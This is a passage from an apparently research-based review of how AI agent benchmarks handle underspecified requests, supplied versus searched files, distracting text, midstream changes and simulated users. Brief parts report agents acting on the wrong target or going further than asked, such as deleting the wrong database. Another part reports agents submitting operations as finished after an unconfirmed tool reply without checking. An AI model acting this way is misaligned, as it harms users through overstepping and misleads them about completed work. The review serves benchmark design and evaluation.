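| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Database queries | 80% | 76% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Search | 65% | 46% |
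| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 86% | 80% |

Both studies draw word problems from GSM8K, yet one model lost 18 points and the other 3. The studies used different models and also different simulated users. Chen and colleagues told their simulated user to be lazy and volunteer little, while the one in Tack and colleagues' study supplies the missing facts in two scripted steps, with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Chen and colleagues' results on database queries also call for caution, because five of their eight models, from several developers, scored between 42% and 43%. Such close agreement suggests that something in the set-up limited the score. The 6-point loss on software repairs is also uncertain, since it amounts to 3 of the 50 problems tested.

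Researchers disagree about whether simulated users make the problem look worse or better than it is. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes much of the loss to a passive user who never corrects the model's wrong assumptions. A real customer who saw the model calculating in the wrong currency would probably object. Laban and colleagues believe their results understate the problem, because their simulated user eventually supplies every fact and never goes off topic. Both effects are plausible, and simulated conversations alone cannot show which is larger.

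Training can make models better at handling instructions that arrive in pieces. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), it raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on such instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. A developer who looked only at scores on complete prompts would not have known that the model needed this training.

### A shorter brief for professional work

In these experiments, the model eventually receives all the facts, whereas a worker may never get some of them without seeking them out. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this situation on professional tasks.

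GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own jobs, across 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a product such as a report or a slide deck. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's product with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The prompts contain the full context, which the paper lists as a limitation because workers often have to figure out for themselves what the task is.

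To see how much detailed prompts mattered, the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions no longer told the model where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem or exactly how to format the output. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

The test covered one model, on an earlier version of the tasks, and did not separate the effects of the different omissions. If the prompt omits which spreadsheet contains the sales figures, a model can search for them. If the prompt omits the length the client wants, the model has to guess, because GDPval provides no way to ask. A lower score might therefore reflect poor searching, poor guessing or both.

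### Tests of asking and noticing

Several benchmarks from 2026 do let the agent ask for missing information. *ToolTurns* (2026) contains 2,620 incomplete requests. A simulated user supplies the missing details when the agent asks, then makes further requests. The best of nine models completed 69.6% of the subtasks but only 39.8% of the whole conversations. These scores also depend on how well the agent uses 1,827 tools, so they do not separately measure how well it asks questions.

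Some benchmarks study this by varying how much of a task is specified in advance. *AM-Bench* (2026) takes a complete task, makes the goal, context or constraints ambiguous or missing, and compares the results with those for the complete version. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and gives the agent a tool for questioning the user. It measures how much performance drops without the information, how much of it the agent recovers by asking, and how much it gains per question. *UserSWE* (2026) turns 50 coding tasks from published single-prompt benchmarks back into conversations.

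When an instruction is ambiguous, a wrong guess can be worse than an unfinished task. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses 69 families of tasks in running software systems and varies how clear the instruction is while keeping the correct action the same. For example, an instruction to delete "the old database" is dangerous if two databases fit the description. The grader distinguishes safe successes from actions on the wrong target and actions that go further than the user asked. If the agent does nothing, the grader records whether it asked a question, refused, put the task off or returned an empty answer. Across five agent configurations, ambiguity about the target was the main cause of actions on the wrong target, while cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect.

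A worker has to notice that something is missing before they can ask about it. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells data to AI developers, uses tax work to test whether models notice. In one case, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Either date would let her exempt up to $250,000 of gains, which requires having lived there for two of the five years before the sale. But if the sale slipped past August 2027, she could lose the exemption. Anthropic's Opus mentioned this deadline in all five attempts, and OpenAI's Astra mentioned it in none.

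Another client, a silo service company, assumes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log records crews working in five states. An agent that accepts the client's description could get every calculation right and still give bad advice. If the prompt had specified tax obligations in five states, the agent would not have needed to notice the discrepancy.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts on the 50 tax assignments. To pass, an attempt must meet at least 95% of the criteria in a rubric, which also covers calculations and supporting evidence. The low pass rate therefore reflects a strict threshold and many possible errors, not just a failure to notice problems. A matched variant in which Anna asks about later deadlines would show how much the failure to notice problems contributes to the low pass rate.

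### Is a vague task hard or only arbitrary?

Benchmark designers have a serious objection to leaving information out of a prompt. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay that draws on the experience of Terminal-Bench contributors, describes task authors who start with a prompt that works and then delete words until the model fails. Bercovich thinks this only makes the model guess a fact that the author has withheld, without making the task hard.

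As a rough check that a task description is complete, Bercovich suggests imagining two experts who each write a grader from it. Any solution that passes one grader should pass the other. "Sort out the service dates" would fail this check, since one expert might grade the pension dates and the other the holiday dates. For disputed tasks, Bercovich proposes adding the missing fact to the prompt. If a very hard task then becomes very easy, it was only testing whether the agent knew that fact.

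This describes the scikit-learn item well, since nothing the agent had would have led it to the exact wording of the warning. But Anna's case might fail the same check. If she had asked about later deadlines, Astra might well have found the right one. That wouldn't make the original task arbitrary, because a client pays a tax adviser partly to raise issues the client hasn't thought of.

The difference is that the agent could work out Anna's deadline from the tax rule and the date she had moved out. Bercovich also requires that a task's author be able to give a complete path from the instructions to the answer, which captures this difference better. If "instructions" includes the files the agent can open and the people it can question, Anna's case meets this requirement and the scikit-learn item does not. It would become fair if the agent could ask a simulated developer what the warning should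 say.

A task that allows more than one reading still needs a grader that can handle each of them. Bercovich accepts that a grader could allow every reasonable approach, but considers it simpler to tighten the instruction, because graders are the hard part. The evidence supports this concern. GDPval's human graders can accept different approaches, but each comparison took them over an hour, and two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Loosening an automatic test may let incomplete work pass. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found some tests that checked too little and others that demanded too much.

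A benchmark can also give an agent credit for stating how it interpreted the task. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of research agents by whether they ask a question, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of having noticed the gap in the request. A report that begins "I have assumed you mean pension dates" is more useful than one based on the same unstated assumption, even if the assumption is wrong. Giving credit this way suits work that is easy to redo, but it would be a poor rule for irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

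A benchmark can also reward questions, but a grader that only counted them would favour an agent that always asks. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask more selectively, therefore reports two figures. Its agent asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, which need no question, the agent correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Methods that asked about equally often could differ substantially on the second measure.

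The designer can also grade only the finished work. The simulated user answers the agent's questions, and the original tests then score the result, so a question helps only if the agent uses the answer well. This keeps the fixed answer key that Bercovich wants while leaving the agent to find out what it needs. But it doesn't account for the user's time. A manager asked ten questions about service dates may decide to do the job without the agent. *LHAW* partly addresses this by varying how burdensome the agent believes a question to be.

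These methods work less well for testing whether an agent notices a problem. To grade Anna's case, an expert had to know about the deadline and put it in the rubric. An agent that raised a different, equally valid issue might get no credit for it, while one that listed every possible tax risk might get credit for the deadline even if Anna would never have found it in the list. A fair grader would have to judge which warnings were worth her attention, and that depends on her circumstances as well as on tax law.

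## What changes when someone else has chosen the relevant material?

Even with a complete brief, the employee in the merger has to find the merger agreement and the right staff list among everything else on the company's drives. The benchmark version supplies only those two files, which gives away part of the answer. The model no longer has to work out whether the agreement or the old handbook applies, which staff list is current, or whether to look further. An employee who could pick out those two files would already know a good deal about how the firm determines service dates.

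Many benchmarks of office work, including GDPval, supply the relevant files. How much this raises scores depends on how well agents search. If agents always found the right files themselves, supplying those files would only save time.

### The same tasks with nine files or with hundreds

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured the effect with matched variants. Hua and Lian built a fictional drug maker, PharmaCo, before adding the tasks. To create its records, they rewrote historical records on manufacturing, quality, suppliers and regulation that a real firm had donated. An agent takes the place of one of six employees on a given date and can open whatever that employee could have opened, most of which is irrelevant to the task. Two of the six can see 775 files.

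Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events at the company, such as an audit of a supplier's change. The tasks have 72 criteria in total for assessing whether the content of the finished document is ready for sign-off. Each expert also picked the files they thought each task needed, as the author of an ordinary benchmark would, but could not edit or summarise them. They chose a median of nine files per task, or about 1% of the 775 files that one employee could see.

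Three agents then attempted every task eight times, for a total of 192 runs. They had all the employee's files in four of the attempts and used each expert's selection in two. Nothing else differed between the two conditions. For each criterion, the researchers recorded whether the agent passed and whether it had read the evidence the criterion depends on. Seeing a file's name in a folder did not count as reading it.

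Agents passed 68.0% of the criteria when given all the files and 76.7% when given an expert's selection, a difference of 8.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). They reached the necessary evidence for 72.8% of the criteria with all the files and 90.4% with the selection. They read 28.6 files and records per run with all the files and 15.2 with the selection, counting repeats.

| Agent | Criteria passed, all files | Criteria passed, expert's files | Gain in evidence reached |
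|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.5% | 85.8% | 12.8 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.3% | 78.1% | 17.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 66.7% | 22.3 points |

The agents ranked in the same order in both conditions, but Opus's lead over Grok shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7. Hua and Lian conclude that much of Opus's lead comes from being better at finding evidence, which matters less when an expert has already chosen the files.

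### Finding the evidence and using it

Agents might score lower with all the files because they fail to find the evidence, or because the extra material confuses them even after they find it. The study's counts help separate these explanations. With all the files, agents passed 517 of the 614 criteria for which they had read the evidence (84.2%), and 53 of the 228 for which they had not (23.2%). Some passes without the listed evidence are expected, since an agent may reach a correct answer by another route.

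Suppose that agents with all the files had reached the evidence as often as they did with an expert's selection, and had passed at the same two rates. Their score would have been

0.904 × 0.842 + 0.096 × 0.232 ≈ 0.78

or 78%. The raw score with the experts' files was 76.9%, so the difference in finding evidence is enough to explain the whole gap. Once agents had read the evidence, they did about as well with hundreds of files available (84.2%) as with nine (82.7%).

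This calculation assumes that the criteria whose evidence agents missed were no harder than the rest. If evidence that is hard to find is also hard to interpret, reaching it would help less than predicted. But the prediction is close to what happened when agents reached more evidence, so the error is probably small.

The choice of files also changes which weakness the benchmark mainly reveals. When agents had all the files, they had not read the evidence in 175 of the 272 failures that the researchers could classify (64%). When they had only an expert's files, they had read the evidence in 133 of 196 failures (68%). A developer who saw only the second set of results would conclude that agents mainly need to get better at using documents. In a workplace where staff have hundreds of files, the more common problem would be that agents don't read the right ones.

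GPT-5.6 Sol had some trouble with both. At the average pass rates, reaching the evidence for 22.3% more of the criteria should have raised its score by about 14 points, but it gained only 7.

### How reliable is an expert's selection?

In one of the eight tasks, "validation defense", agents did worse with the experts' files, passing 65.7% of the criteria compared with 78.7% when they had all the files. They reached the listed evidence equally often in both conditions, but after reading it they passed 78.6% of the time with an expert's files and 92.9% with all of them. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts left out related records that the agents needed to understand the evidence. An expert may not notice such an omission, because someone with ten years in the industry can interpret a document without the records a newcomer would need.

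A selection can also make a task impossible. For another task, the second expert at first left out a document that all 14 criteria depend on. The researchers noticed this in a check before the runs, and the expert added it. A benchmark without such a check would have counted every agent's failure on that task as a lack of ability.

It is less clear how much the choice of expert matters once somebody has checked the files. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average (95% interval 4.2 to 9.2), about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. Hua and Lian attribute this to experts making different but reasonable choices. But the two experts chose identical files for three of the eight tasks, and the largest difference was on one of those three. Agents passed 66.7% of that task's criteria in the runs assigned to the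 first expert and 80.0% in those assigned to the second, a 13.3-point difference that can only be due to chance because both sets of runs used the same seven files.

Chance could account for much of the average as well. Each expert's version of a task was run six times, with about 54 scored criteria in total. If each criterion had an independent 77% chance of passing, two identical versions would differ by about 6.5 points on average by chance. This comparison is rough because criteria differ in difficulty and results within a run are related. More runs would be needed to show how much the experts' choices contributed.

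Hua and Lian recommend that benchmark authors report how they selected the materials and, if possible, also test a selection made by a second person. The omitted document is reason enough to do both, whatever the true size of the 6.6-point effect.

The main result, the 8.7-point gap, is also imprecise. It comes from one company and eight tasks, and its interval runs from a negligible effect to a large one. No single task accounts for the gap, since leaving out any one of them gives a difference between 6.4 and 11.8 points. But the interval for the second expert's selections alone includes zero (−1.2 to 16.7). The study used few tasks partly because of its cost, which was about $18,000, mostly for the experts' time. The result also comes from very narrow selections. If an expert had picked fifty files, agents might have had more searching to do, but also more of the background that was missing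 from validation defense.

### Supplied and searched files in other kinds of work

Supplying the right documents helped more in a test of customer service. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), agents helped simulated bank customers using a collection of 698 documents on products, procedures and tools. Each task requires 18.6 of these documents on average. When the prompt contained exactly the documents a task required, agents completed 32.2% of tasks on average. When agents had to search for them, the average was 19.2% with the best search method.

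Supplying the documents also changed which model came first. Claude 4.5 Opus led GPT-5.2 by 39.7% to 32.7% when both had the right documents, but GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, by 25.5% to 24.7%, when they searched with the best method.

Even when given the right documents, agents failed about two thirds of these tasks, so most of the difficulty was in applying the bank's rules. The success rates look much worse than those in WorkWorlds partly because an agent must get the whole task right to succeed. An agent that passed each of nine independent criteria 84% of the time would pass all nine about 21% of the time.

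Programming has the longest record of such comparisons. When the original *SWE-bench* appeared in 2023, models generally could not browse a code repository themselves, so a keyword search selected files for the prompt. Claude 2 fixed 1.96% of issues when given the retrieved files and 4.8% when given the files that the real fix had changed. The paper calls the second setting less realistic because an engineer may not know in advance which files to change.

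Coding agents have since become much better at finding files. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports that agents located every file they needed to edit in 88.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the project. On average, they mentioned about 50 files per run but opened only 6.5. Supplying the files would now make little difference on these projects. But the projects are well-known public Python libraries, and models may have learned their layout in training. They could not have learned the layout of a private company's drives that way.

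Telling an agent which files to change may not help much if the hard part is working out the repair. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 511 problems in code that describes electronic circuits. Claude Code solved 38.6% of them unaided and 39.9% when told which files the developers had changed. With this help, it solved 120 problems it had failed unaided, but failed 113 it had previously solved. Some of those changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. A fault in a circuit can spread through many connected modules, so an agent can have the right file open and still fail to find the right repair.

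These results do not support subtracting a fixed amount from scores on benchmarks that supply the files. The effect was 13 points in banking, 9 at PharmaCo and about 1 in circuit design. It depends on how hard the evidence is to find and whether the agent can use it. It may also depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), replacing a large body of company data with only the evidence for each question helped weaker models most.

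A benchmark with a large file system cannot measure how supplying the relevant files changes performance unless it also includes a condition in which they are supplied. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has workspaces for five fictional professionals, including a logistics manager and a researcher. The workspaces contain 20,476 files in total, and the average task depends on fewer than five of them. On a subset of 100 tasks, agents met between about 27% and 60% of the grading criteria, while human experts who could use agents as assistants met 80.7%.

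The two most common failures were missing content and faulty reasoning. Missing content suggests that agents overlooked relevant files, but they may have read the files and failed to use them. The 20-point gap between the best agent and the human experts cannot be attributed to searching, because no agent was given the necessary files directly for comparison.

The benchmark does help identify what agents overlook. For each task, annotators recorded the files it requires and the relations between them, such as which report is a later version of another. Agents were better at identifying relevant files than at working out these relations, and they did especially poorly on tasks that required tracing a document's history. For example, an agent in an office can find a staff list, read it correctly and still get the service dates wrong because someone replaced that list in March.

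### Clutter that hides and clutter that misleads

The extra files at PharmaCo made the evidence harder to find but did little to lower an agent's performance once it had found it. Hua and Lian point out that this partly conflicts with earlier research, in which irrelevant text lowered performance even when the necessary information was present.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that the earlier experiments put the irrelevant text directly into the prompt. Agents at PharmaCo read fewer than thirty files and records in an average run, so most of the clutter never reached the model. When Shi and colleagues put all 698 banking documents in the prompt, the best models completed only about 12% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did twice as well when it had to search. The first SWE-bench experiments had a similar result. Increasing the retrieved code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) raised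 the share of needed files that were included in the prompt from 30% to 51% on average, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance can drop as the input grows, even if the evidence is present and the added text contains little or nothing to distract the model. Unrelated sentences can also interfere in short prompts. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a model complete the phrase "The capital of Germany is". Putting an unrelated sentence about computers before the phrase lowered the model's internal score for "Berlin" by 2.3 units, almost as much as a false statement that the capital is Munich (2.6). They tested fairly small open models on short, simple prompts, so the effect may be weaker in the agents that companies use for office work.

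Unhelpful text usually does much more damage when it looks relevant. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of unhelpful text to eleven existing test sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document added, and to 48.0 with text written to look relevant to the question. Tools such as search improved models' results on clean inputs but worsened them when unhelpful text was added. Lee and colleagues think that agents rely on what their tools return and carry an early mistake into later steps.

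A small number of misleading passages may be enough to reduce a model's accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept the length of the input fixed and gradually replaced harmless filler with passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. In a typical case, most of the loss in accuracy occurred early. On one test set, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss had occurred by the time a tenth of the filler was replaced.

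They explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives different weights to different parts of its input. The weights have to add up to one, so the passages compete for them. If p is the share of the distracting passages that look relevant, the weight on the passage with the answer is

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a is the pull of the distracting passages, relative to the correct one, if all of them were filler, b is their pull if all of them looked relevant, and c is the pull of the rest of the prompt. Because passages that look relevant attract more attention, b is larger than a. Take a = 10, b = 300 and c = 0 as an illustration. The weight on the correct passage starts at 9.1%, falls to 2.5% when a tenth of the filler has been replaced, and ends at 0.3% when all of it has. Three quarters of the loss therefore comes from the first tenth.

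Because of the same curve, removing only some of the misleading passages helps little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly because it shortened the input, and that removing misleading passages made a substantial difference only when almost none remained. If this also holds for stronger models, supplying curated files gives a bigger advantage than one would expect from the number of files. An expert can leave out every outdated version, whereas an agent that searches fairly well may still open one or two of them and lose much of the benefit.

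In *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading files in working folders affect agents. They reconstructed tasks from real sessions on DuMate, an agent platform run by the Chinese company Baidu, then added outdated backups, duplicates and files with conflicting values, leaving the files the agent needed unchanged. Five agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the most clutter, four of them lost between 9.5 and 20.1 points, while DuMate lost only 1.7. Several of the researchers work for Baidu and the tasks come from DuMate's users, so DuMate's result may not carry over to other companies' folders. But the other four agents' losses also varied by about a factor of two, which suggests that the harness strongly affects how well a model copes with misleading files.

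The added files in DuMateBench both lengthen the search and contain wrong answers, so its results do not show how much each lowers scores. Three matched versions of the merger task could separate the two effects. The first would supply only the two correct files, the second would add several hundred unrelated ones, and the third would replace some of the unrelated files with old staff lists and drafts of the merger agreement. The drop in scores from the first version to the second would measure the effect of searching, and any further drop in the third would measure the effect of misleading files.

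## What changes when nothing moves while the agent works?

Nothing in the benchmark version of the merger job changes on its own while the model works, either. According to Barres and colleagues, the agent's actions are often the only source of change in a benchmark, and few developers claim to include any other source.

A midstream change is a change in requirements, facts or surroundings that happens after the agent has started work and that the agent did not cause. In the merger job, the manager could ask for pension dates instead of holiday dates, or move the deadline from Friday to Wednesday. The benefits administrator could correct an employee's start date. A payroll clerk could update some of the same records without telling the agent, or the payroll system could fail halfway through an entry.

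Each of these changes calls for a different response. A revised requirement may leave the agent with finished work that is accurate but useless. When a fact is corrected, the request stays the same but some of the answers are wrong. A failed tool can leave the agent unsure what it has already done, and an earlier deadline may rule out a careful method that was sensible under the original one.

### Why timing matters

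Suppose an agent has to settle service dates for 40 employees, and the same morning the company's lawyers amend the merger agreement in a way that affects 12 of the employees. The table shows what the agent would have to do if the amendment arrived just after each step. The tasks are cumulative, so the later the amendment arrives, the more the agent has to do.

| Time | Step | What the agent must do if the amendment arrives now |
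|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The manager asks for the 40 dates | Read the amended agreement |
| 9:30 | The agent calculates the dates | Recalculate 12 of them |
| 10:00 | The agent enters the dates in the payroll system | Correct 12 entries and leave the other 28 alone |
| 10:30 | The agent sends the dates to the benefits administrator | Tell the administrator which dates have changed |
| 11:30 | The administrator writes to all 40 employees about their holiday | Find out which letters are wrong and have them corrected |

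An amendment that arrives at 9:00 tests only whether the agent reads it, and an ordinary benchmark with fixed files could include it. If it arrives at 11:30, the agent has to notice it, work out which finished work relied on the old clause, undo that work, and repair what someone else has built on it. An agent that only recalculated all 40 dates would get them right but leave 12 employees with letters that state the wrong holiday.

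A developer's statement that a benchmark includes changing requirements is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the changes arrive.

### Building and scoring a test that changes

The designer first has to decide what triggers the change, and one option is a clock. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which an agent uses a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Each scenario has a starting state and a set of events scheduled at fixed times or relative to other events. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates its answer, so a message can arrive before the model has finished.

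The other option is to have the agent's own actions trigger the change. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) delivers each correction when the agent first uses the affected information, for example by opening a document.

If a clock triggers the correction, every agent gets it at the same time, but a fast agent may already have booked the taxi while a slow one is still reading. An action trigger sends the correction at the same point in each agent's work, so the designer can make sure there is something to repair. That makes it better for testing whether an agent can repair its work, while a clock is better for testing whether an agent meets deadlines.

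The designer also has to decide which end states count as correct after the change. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) checks only the final state in its telecom customer-service tasks, such as whether the customer's phone has a connection. AGIBenchmark accepts any valid final state, such as any itinerary that meets the traveller's constraints, and checks separately whether the agent broke a rule along the way. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed for every task that a solution based on the outdated information would fail, so that an agent couldn't pass by ignoring the correction.

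These choices determine how the benchmark treats rework. Suppose an agent books a train, learns that the conference has moved, cancels the ticket and books another. A grader that looks only at the final state gives full marks. AGIBenchmark also gives full marks unless the agent breaks a rule of the task, such as never holding two tickets for the same journey. A violation still counts if the agent repairs it later.

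Gaia2 is stricter. Its grader compares every action that changes something with a reference sequence written by human annotators, and the number of such actions has to match. The agent can look things up as often as it likes, but an unexpected booking would apparently count as a failure even if the agent cancelled it. This makes sense for irreversible actions, such as sending an email, but is less fair to an agent that acted promptly on information that was correct at the time.

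### Gaia2: reacting to events and keeping up with the clock

Gaia2 has 800 scenarios in five groups. In one from the "Adaptability" group, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend, who may reply to suggest another time or another property. The instruction tells the agent in advance to update the calendar if she does. The harness also puts important notifications into the model's context. The agent therefore has to react correctly, but it doesn't have to anticipate changes or check for them.

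At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 completed 69.2% of the "Execution" scenarios, which mainly require a long series of actions, and 40.4% of the Adaptability scenarios. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of change.

Froger and colleagues ran the "Time" scenarios in two matched variants, one that counted the time the model spent generating answers and one that didn't. In one scenario, the agent asks colleagues who will order a taxi and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 completed none of the scenarios when generation time counted and 34.4% when it didn't. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Much of the failure therefore came from slow answers rather than poor decisions, and a provider could improve the score by running the same model on faster hardware.

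To test robustness to noise, the team added failing tools and irrelevant events, such as spam, to a subset of 160 scenarios. GPT-5 completed 35.4% of these, compared with an average of 48.2% across the five ordinary groups. The comparison is approximate because the subset may be easier or harder than the full set.

All these results are for models from 2025. The newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* dates from September 2025, and GPT-5 leads with 42.1% overall. Current models would probably do much better.

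### τ²-bench: when the user also acts

In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the agent helps a customer whose phone has stopped working properly. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can change settings on the phone, such as airplane mode. A language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone.

In the version where the agent acts alone, Barres, Dong and colleagues gave it a written summary of the problem and control of the phone. When the agent had to guide a customer instead, success rates fell by about 20 points, to 34% for GPT-4.1 and 42% for o4-mini. In a third version, the agent still guided the customer but received the full list of steps that would fix the problem. Both models did better with the list, so working out the solution was also part of the difficulty.

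The drop was large in 2025, but it has since nearly disappeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score in the original paper, at 49%. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects published scores, now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. With scores this high, having to guide a customer can barely be lowering them.

However, this is a mild form of change. The simulated customer changes the phone's settings, but normally only after the agent asks. The designers chose this limit to make the customer's behaviour more predictable. If the customer switched airplane mode back on by mistake while the agent was repairing the account, that would be a midstream change in the full sense.

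### AGIBenchmark: corrections and unclear replies

AGIBenchmark isolates the effect of a correction by presenting each of its 24 invented tasks in two versions with the same required result and grader. The tasks include booking travel, processing refunds, matching invoices and repairing code. In the basic version, the agent has the final information from the start. In the corrected version, it starts with one outdated item and later receives a notice of what has changed.

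Zhu and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models small enough to run on a single machine. The models completed 129 of 360 attempts (36%) on the basic versions and 97 of 360 (27%) on the corrected ones. In 52 pairs of attempts, the model succeeded on the basic version but failed on the corrected one, and in 20 the reverse happened. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these changes are due to chance. But if the corrections had made no difference, chance should have produced about as many changes in one direction as in the other.

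Most of these corrections arrive when the agent first accesses the affected information, usually before it has acted on it. In the merger schedule, that would be close to 9:00. Zhu and colleagues say the comparison mainly measures whether an agent takes up an announced correction and redoes its reasoning, "not whether it can undo actions already taken". They add that it does not test whether an agent can detect an unannounced change.

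The three software tasks differ from the others because the correction arrives after the agent's first edit to a file. On these tasks, seven attempts went from failure to success and only one went from success to failure. Three tasks are too few to show that late corrections are harmless, and a draft program is easy to change because nobody else has used it yet. The notice may also have drawn the agent's attention to a rule it would otherwise have overlooked.

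A third version of twelve tasks deals with unreliable tools. When the agent first submits an operation, such as a refund, the system replies that the result is not yet confirmed. Each model faced this situation twice and got the same reply both times, but the refund had gone through in only one of the runs. An agent that tries again may pay the customer twice, while one that does nothing may leave the customer unpaid. An agent can avoid both mistakes by checking the order.

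| Version of the twelve tasks | Completed |
|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 (39%) |
| Unclear reply, operation had succeeded | 67 of 180 (37%) |
| Unclear reply, operation had failed | 14 of 180 (8%) |

Agents received the unclear reply in 310 runs. In 235 of these, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully repeated the operation, and in most of those runs it submitted its work as finished. When the operation had failed, none of the agents that behaved this way completed the task. The two best models, versions of Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, each completed 11 of the 12 tasks after a normal reply, but only about half of the runs with an unclear one. A benchmark in which the operation always succeeded would have shown almost no drop in completion.

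Larger models may check more often. There is no comparable experiment yet for the case at the bottom of the merger schedule, in which an agent has to repair work that others have already relied on.

### Accidental drift and scheduled change

Designers have a good reason to keep a benchmark fixed, since outside changes can break its tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, went through extensive checks before its release, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the tasks were defective. Twelve of the 28 (43%) had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package, a public web service or a web page.

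This drift makes comparisons unreliable. If a package changes in April, an agent tested in March and one tested in May have taken different tests, and nobody can tell whether a difference in their scores comes from the agents or the package. The researchers removed outside dependencies where they could and froze the versions of the rest. They released the repaired benchmark as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

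The repairs as a whole, which also covered unclear instructions and tight resource limits, changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Nineteen agents stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.958), though some moved by up to three places. Most of the improvement came from tasks whose graders had rejected valid solutions.

Drift had not made the benchmark harder overall. It was the only defect in eight tasks, and their average pass rate fell slightly after the repair, from 44.8% to 40.2%. Nearly half of that fall comes from one task, in which a broken set-up had left the grader without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong ones. Accidental drift can therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

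Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the environment makes a test more reproducible but somewhat less realistic, since programmers often deal with packages that have changed. A designer can still have both by scheduling the change. A benchmark could store the old and new versions of a package and swap them at the same point in every run. Each agent would then face the same change, and another team could repeat the test a year later. Gaia2's timed messages and AGIBenchmark's corrections already work this way.

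Scheduled changes give the designer more parts to maintain. Buchanan and colleagues audited another collection of tasks and found several adapted from Gaia2 whose grader rejected correct solutions because part of it ran at the wrong time.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Benchmarks can easily repeat a scheduled message but not a conversation with a person, so many rely on simulated users. Two teams have compared simulated users with real people in customer service.

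In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier to help. They tended to give all the details at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return and wait to be asked for the order number. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

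Choosing a different model does not reliably solve the problem. More capable models were not consistently more realistic, and four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour did worse than most of the general ones. Agents succeeded less often with these four than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions. Describing real customers' habits in the prompt made some behaviours more lifelike but lowered the simulator's overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on the team's 100-point index.

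The second comparison suggests that the bias depends on the task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks across six levels of difficulty, measured by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, where all five runs had failed, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

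The first result is partly an effect of how the researchers chose the tasks, since some tasks that fail five times in a row would succeed on a sixth attempt with the same simulator. The choice of tasks cannot easily explain the second result. The agent averaged about 68% across all the retail tasks with that simulator, so a repeat would more likely have moved the 60% group up than down. But each level contains only three tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

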